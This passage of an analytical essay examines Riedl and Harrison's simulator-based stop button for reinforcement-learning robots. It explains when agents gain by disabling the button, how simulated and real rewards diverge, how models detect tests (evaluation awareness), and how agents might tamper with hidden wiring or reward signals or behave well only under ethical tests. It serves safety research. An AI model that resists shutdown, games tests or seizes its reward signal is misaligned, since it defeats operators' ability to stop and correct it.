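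In the task-cell example, a basic policy-gradient method credits "stay" with all the discounted reward that follows it, which is 100 if nobody presses the button but only 90.1 if one forced move comes next. Recording the forced move correctly doesn't help, because the lost reward still counts against the earlier choice. An agent that had disabled the button would likewise get credit for avoiding the loss. To correct this, designers would have to add back what the robot would have earned without the press. Riedl's simulated world could supply that reward directly, which may make it a better fit for policy-gradient training than the override. However, Riedl and Harrison tested it only with tabular Q-learning.

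## What must be true of the simulator and of the agent?

Riedl's method did well in a grid world that a program could copy exactly, with an agent that could not affect the software behind the button. Neither condition is guaranteed for a warehouse robot. The method also depends on what the agent can work out about its situation and whether it values reward or real results.

### Neither harder nor easier

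Riedl and Harrison say the simulator must produce data in the same form as the robot's sensors, such as realistic images for a camera or a point cloud (a set of measured positions on nearby surfaces) for a depth sensor. Its physics must also be realistic enough that an action has the same outcome in the simulation as in the real world. To build the simulator, designers first have to scan the workplace in three dimensions.

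If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may associate the button with worse results and learn to avoid it. Suppose poorly simulated physics lowers the reward in the earlier example from 10 to 9 a step. The agent then loses 20 points, before discounting, during a 20-step interruption, whereas it lost only 11 from an ordinary press that dragged the robot one cell.

An easier simulated task has the opposite effect. If the simulation gives a reward of 11 per step, the agent gains an extra point for every step it spends there. It loses 22 points by walking to a button in the next cell and pressing it, so it comes out ahead if the interruption lasts longer than 22 steps. Riedl and Harrison consider a smaller gain, which arises if the simulated agent is between rewards when the real robot reaches its best one, and argue that the agent would lose more than this by walking to the button.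 That is plausible for a gain on a single step, but a simulation that is too easy gives extra reward on every step.

For a Q-learner, the real and simulated worlds have to give the same rewards but don't have to look alike. Appearance matters indirectly, because an agent that misreads a simulated scene will earn less reward in it.

### How close are today's simulators?

In 2018, Riedl and Harrison predicted that an agent would soon be unable to tell a game engine's 3D rendering from the real world. They pointed out that agents trained in video games could already apply some of what they had learned to real scenes.

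Seven years later, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, concluded that no perfect simulator exists and that perfect fidelity is computationally infeasible for realistic robots. Besides having imperfect graphics, simulators often reduce the contact between a hand and an object to a few points, so a grip that holds in simulation can slip in reality. Many also model motors as responding instantly and omit the gaps and interference in real depth-sensor data. Robots trained in simulation have still done very well in reality, even beating human champions at drone racing. But a policy can work despite many differences between simulation and reality, whereas Riedl's button requires the rewards in the two to match.

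Aljalbout and colleagues also note that simulated people are usually simplified figures with preset movements. This is a particular problem for a stop button because an operator is most likely to press it when somebody is close to the robot. The simulation would have to continue from that moment with a convincing copy of the person.

Better graphics may not stop a robot's software from distinguishing simulation from reality. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies to push a T-shaped block by imitating both real and simulated demonstrations. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a policy's internal activity which world it was in. For all four policies tested, the classifier was 100% accurate at the stage that encodes the camera images and 74% to 93% accurate at the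 final stage. The policies kept this information because the difference in physics changed the best action. Performance fell when the researchers used a second simulator in place of reality and removed the visual differences but not the physical ones.

A newer kind of simulator is a neural network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action. Researchers call these networks world models too, but here they replace the robot's surroundings and are not part of the agent. Some track reality closely. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) reported a correlation of 0.989 between scores in a generated world and scores on real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each compared over the same 90 sessions, but its generated world replayed each policy's recorded actions, so the policies did not react to it.

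A high correlation means that policies which do better in reality also do better in the generated world, but that isn't enough for Riedl's purpose. If the generated world added ten percentage points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be 1, yet the agent would earn more reward whenever somebody pressed the button and moved it into that world.

Several comparisons do find an error in this direction. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks tended to be easier in both generated worlds than they were for real robots. That comparison used five real and eleven generated attempts for each task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that much of the bias in an existing generated world came from showing failed grasps as successes. On the trend line for those results, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that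 succeeds 80% of the time gains only about two points. A beginner would therefore gain most from the simulation. The paper's improved model almost eliminated the average bias, but its estimates for individual cases were still off by about seven points. *DreamTrue* measured these errors against a conventional simulator, so errors against a real robot could be larger.

Generated worlds can also understate the effect of changes that make a robot fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on pairs of similar scenes, such as two with a basket in slightly different places. A policy's success rate differed sharply between the paired scenes in a conventional simulator, but in 95.2% of cases the difference was too small in the generated world.

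An agent that keeps learning in the simulation could make these errors worse. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. *HaWMPO* (2026) found that false successes in generated worlds biased what robot policies learned there. Correcting for them raised the average success rate to 63.7%, 2.8 points above the best rival method. Because Riedl's agent keeps what it learned in the simulation, it would bring any such exploit back to the real robot.

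### Rare jumps and world models

Even if the rewards match, an agent may notice something odd around the button. Riedl and Harrison answer that a Q-learner has no world model, so it can't recognise a sudden jump in position as unusual. They say an agent with a world model would learn that any state has a small chance of turning into any other, and would treat the jumps as noise as long as interruptions were rare. Riedl warned on his 2016 project page that frequent jumps could spoil learning.

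Suppose the operator presses the button ten times in 1,000 steps, and immediate return leaves the robot three cells from its task each time. A world model can learn to predict every one of these jumps, because the agent's state in Riedl and Harrison's tests includes whether the button is down, and a jump follows every release and never happens otherwise. Without that information the jumps would look like noise, since the chance of one is only 1% averaged over all steps.

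The agent can also use this knowledge to score higher. Each jump takes it off the task for two steps and loses it 22 points, so ten jumps lose it 220. Disabling a button in the next cell loses it only 22. Once the agent's world model includes the effect of disabling the button, the agent can calculate that doing so raises its total score, whereas a Q-learner must first discover this by accident.

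Phased restoration, which delays the agent's return until the real robot is earning its best reward again, can make this knowledge harmless. Whether it is harmful depends on the difference in value between the last simulated state and the first real one. In the earlier example, immediate return lowered the agent's estimate by about 19, but with phased restoration in the grid world the two values match, so the agent loses nothing. An agent that cares only about the reward it receives could understand the whole arrangement and still gain nothing by preventing a press.

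The difference is harder to remove when progress on a task accumulates. A robot might earn 10 for each box it stacks and a bonus for each full pallet of 20. It has earned the bonus before, and it has 12 boxes on the current pallet when the operator presses the button. It stacks six more in the simulation before the release. Because the bonus is the highest reward the agent has observed, the handover has to wait until the real robot earns it by stacking eight boxes. The simulated agent stacks eight boxes too, filling its pallet and putting six on the next. Those six disappear at the handover, so the next bonus comes six boxes later than the agent had reason to expect. If the number of boxes is part of its state, even a Q-learner records the loss. If it isn't, an agent with memory can still learn that bonuses arrive late after a release. Clocks and battery levels could also reveal the switch,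 but they would matter only if they affected reward.

### Can AI systems recognise an artificial situation?

Research on language models suggests that developers can't rely on an agent failing to notice that it is in a simulation. Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models represent this difference internally without being explicitly trained to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a distinction in all six models it examined, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity.

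Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which by answering up to five questions about each. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more like a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

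Those figures show what models can do when asked, not whether they would notice a test unprompted or act on that knowledge. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures prompted and unprompted awareness separately and compares its tests with real coding sessions from the institute. It also notes that models can recognize a test by its subject, because they may have good reason to doubt that anybody would trust them with such high-stakes work.

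The evidence from transcripts applies only loosely to robots, which receive a stream of images and measurements rather than text that can contain odd wording or an implausible request. Wei and colleagues' result is closer to Riedl's case, but it comes from one pushing task and from policies trained by imitation rather than reward. Together, the studies suggest that a capable agent would probably notice the switch. Noticing would do no harm if the agent earns the same reward in both worlds.

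### The hidden wiring

The method also assumes that the agent can't see or change the circuits and code that redirect its data. Riedl and Harrison concede that no safety guarantee would be possible if an agent could do both.

The assumption is reasonable for the paper's agent, which could only move around the grid, do its task or disable the button. It is much less reasonable for an agent that writes and runs software.

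Arnold and Scheutz suggest protecting the wiring by running the AI system inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and putting the switching program in a layer beneath it that the AI cannot access. This protects against changes made from inside the virtual machine. But a robot with hands might still reach the computer that runs the simulator, or its power supply.

An agent that could alter the wiring that delivers its reward might ignore the button. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) warn that advanced reinforcement learners may take over their own reward signal and give themselves the maximum. Their survey concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. An agent that controlled its reward signal would have no reason to do either the real task or the simulated one, although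 it might resist anyone who tried to repair the wiring.

### Simulated boxes and real ones

Riedl's button works only on an agent that values simulated reward as much as real reward. A Q-learner does, because 10 points for a simulated box change the same table entry by the same amount as 10 points for a real one.

A planner whose goal is to have as many real boxes stacked as possible, and which understands what the button does, would disable the button even though the simulation would give it full reward. The presses kept Riedl and Harrison's robot off its task for 263 steps, while disabling the button took only two extra steps. At one box per step, the planner would give up two boxes to avoid losing 263.

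A more realistic simulator would make no difference, because the planner can reach this conclusion before anybody presses the button. Yudkowsky (2017) similarly argues in *Interruptibility* that Orseau and Armstrong's method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not cover a system that foresees being stopped and needs to keep running to achieve its goal. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced system that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. Such a planner would have a motive to attack the hidden wiring as well as the button.

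Designers may have other safety reasons to build agents of this kind. Everitt and colleagues report that agents with a world model and a preprogrammed reward function are much less prone to take over their reward signal. These agents judge predicted outcomes by a fixed standard, so a tampered signal is worth little to them, but simulated boxes could be worthless to them for the same reason. An agent that maximizes only the reward it receives is easier to satisfy with a simulation, but it also has more incentive to interfere with the source of that reward.

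### Is a button too late?

Arnold and Scheutz argue that even if Riedl's button works as he intends, somebody still has to notice a problem and press the button in time. They describe a self-driving car that gradually unlearns how to recognise pedestrians waiting at junctions, because recognising them forces it to slow down. Its operator might see no reason to intervene until the car had driven through a junction at speed.

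Arnold and Scheutz discuss Riedl by name and cite his 2016 project page. The review by Everitt and colleagues summarises Arnold and Scheutz's alternative but does not cover Riedl's button. It mentions Riedl and Harrison only for separate work on learning reward functions from stories.

That alternative, which they call an ethical core, regularly tests a simulated copy of the robot, as described earlier. It matches the simulation to the robot's current surroundings and gives the copy a scenario with a known right answer. In one of their examples, a rescue robot earns credit for reporting wounded people and has learned to wound people so that it can report them. The copy would probably attack simulated people, and the ethical core would then shut down the real robot.

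Arnold and Scheutz's proposal depends on concealment even more than Riedl's does, because a system that detects an ethical test can behave well until the test is over. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers designed cars to reduce their emissions during inspections. A Q-learner that detects Riedl's simulation still has no reason to resist if the rewards match. The findings on language models are therefore a more direct problem for Arnold and Scheutz's proposal than for Riedl's.

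Arnold and Scheutz reply that a computer can easily generate a moral dilemma with its solution, while the system under test will find the solution hard to work out. This doesn't stop a system from cheating if it already knows the right answer and only has to recognise the test. They accept that passing does not guarantee good behaviour. They also see a use for Riedl's idea, because a system that failed could stay in the simulation while people decided what to do with it. They would keep a stop button as a backup alongside other safeguards.
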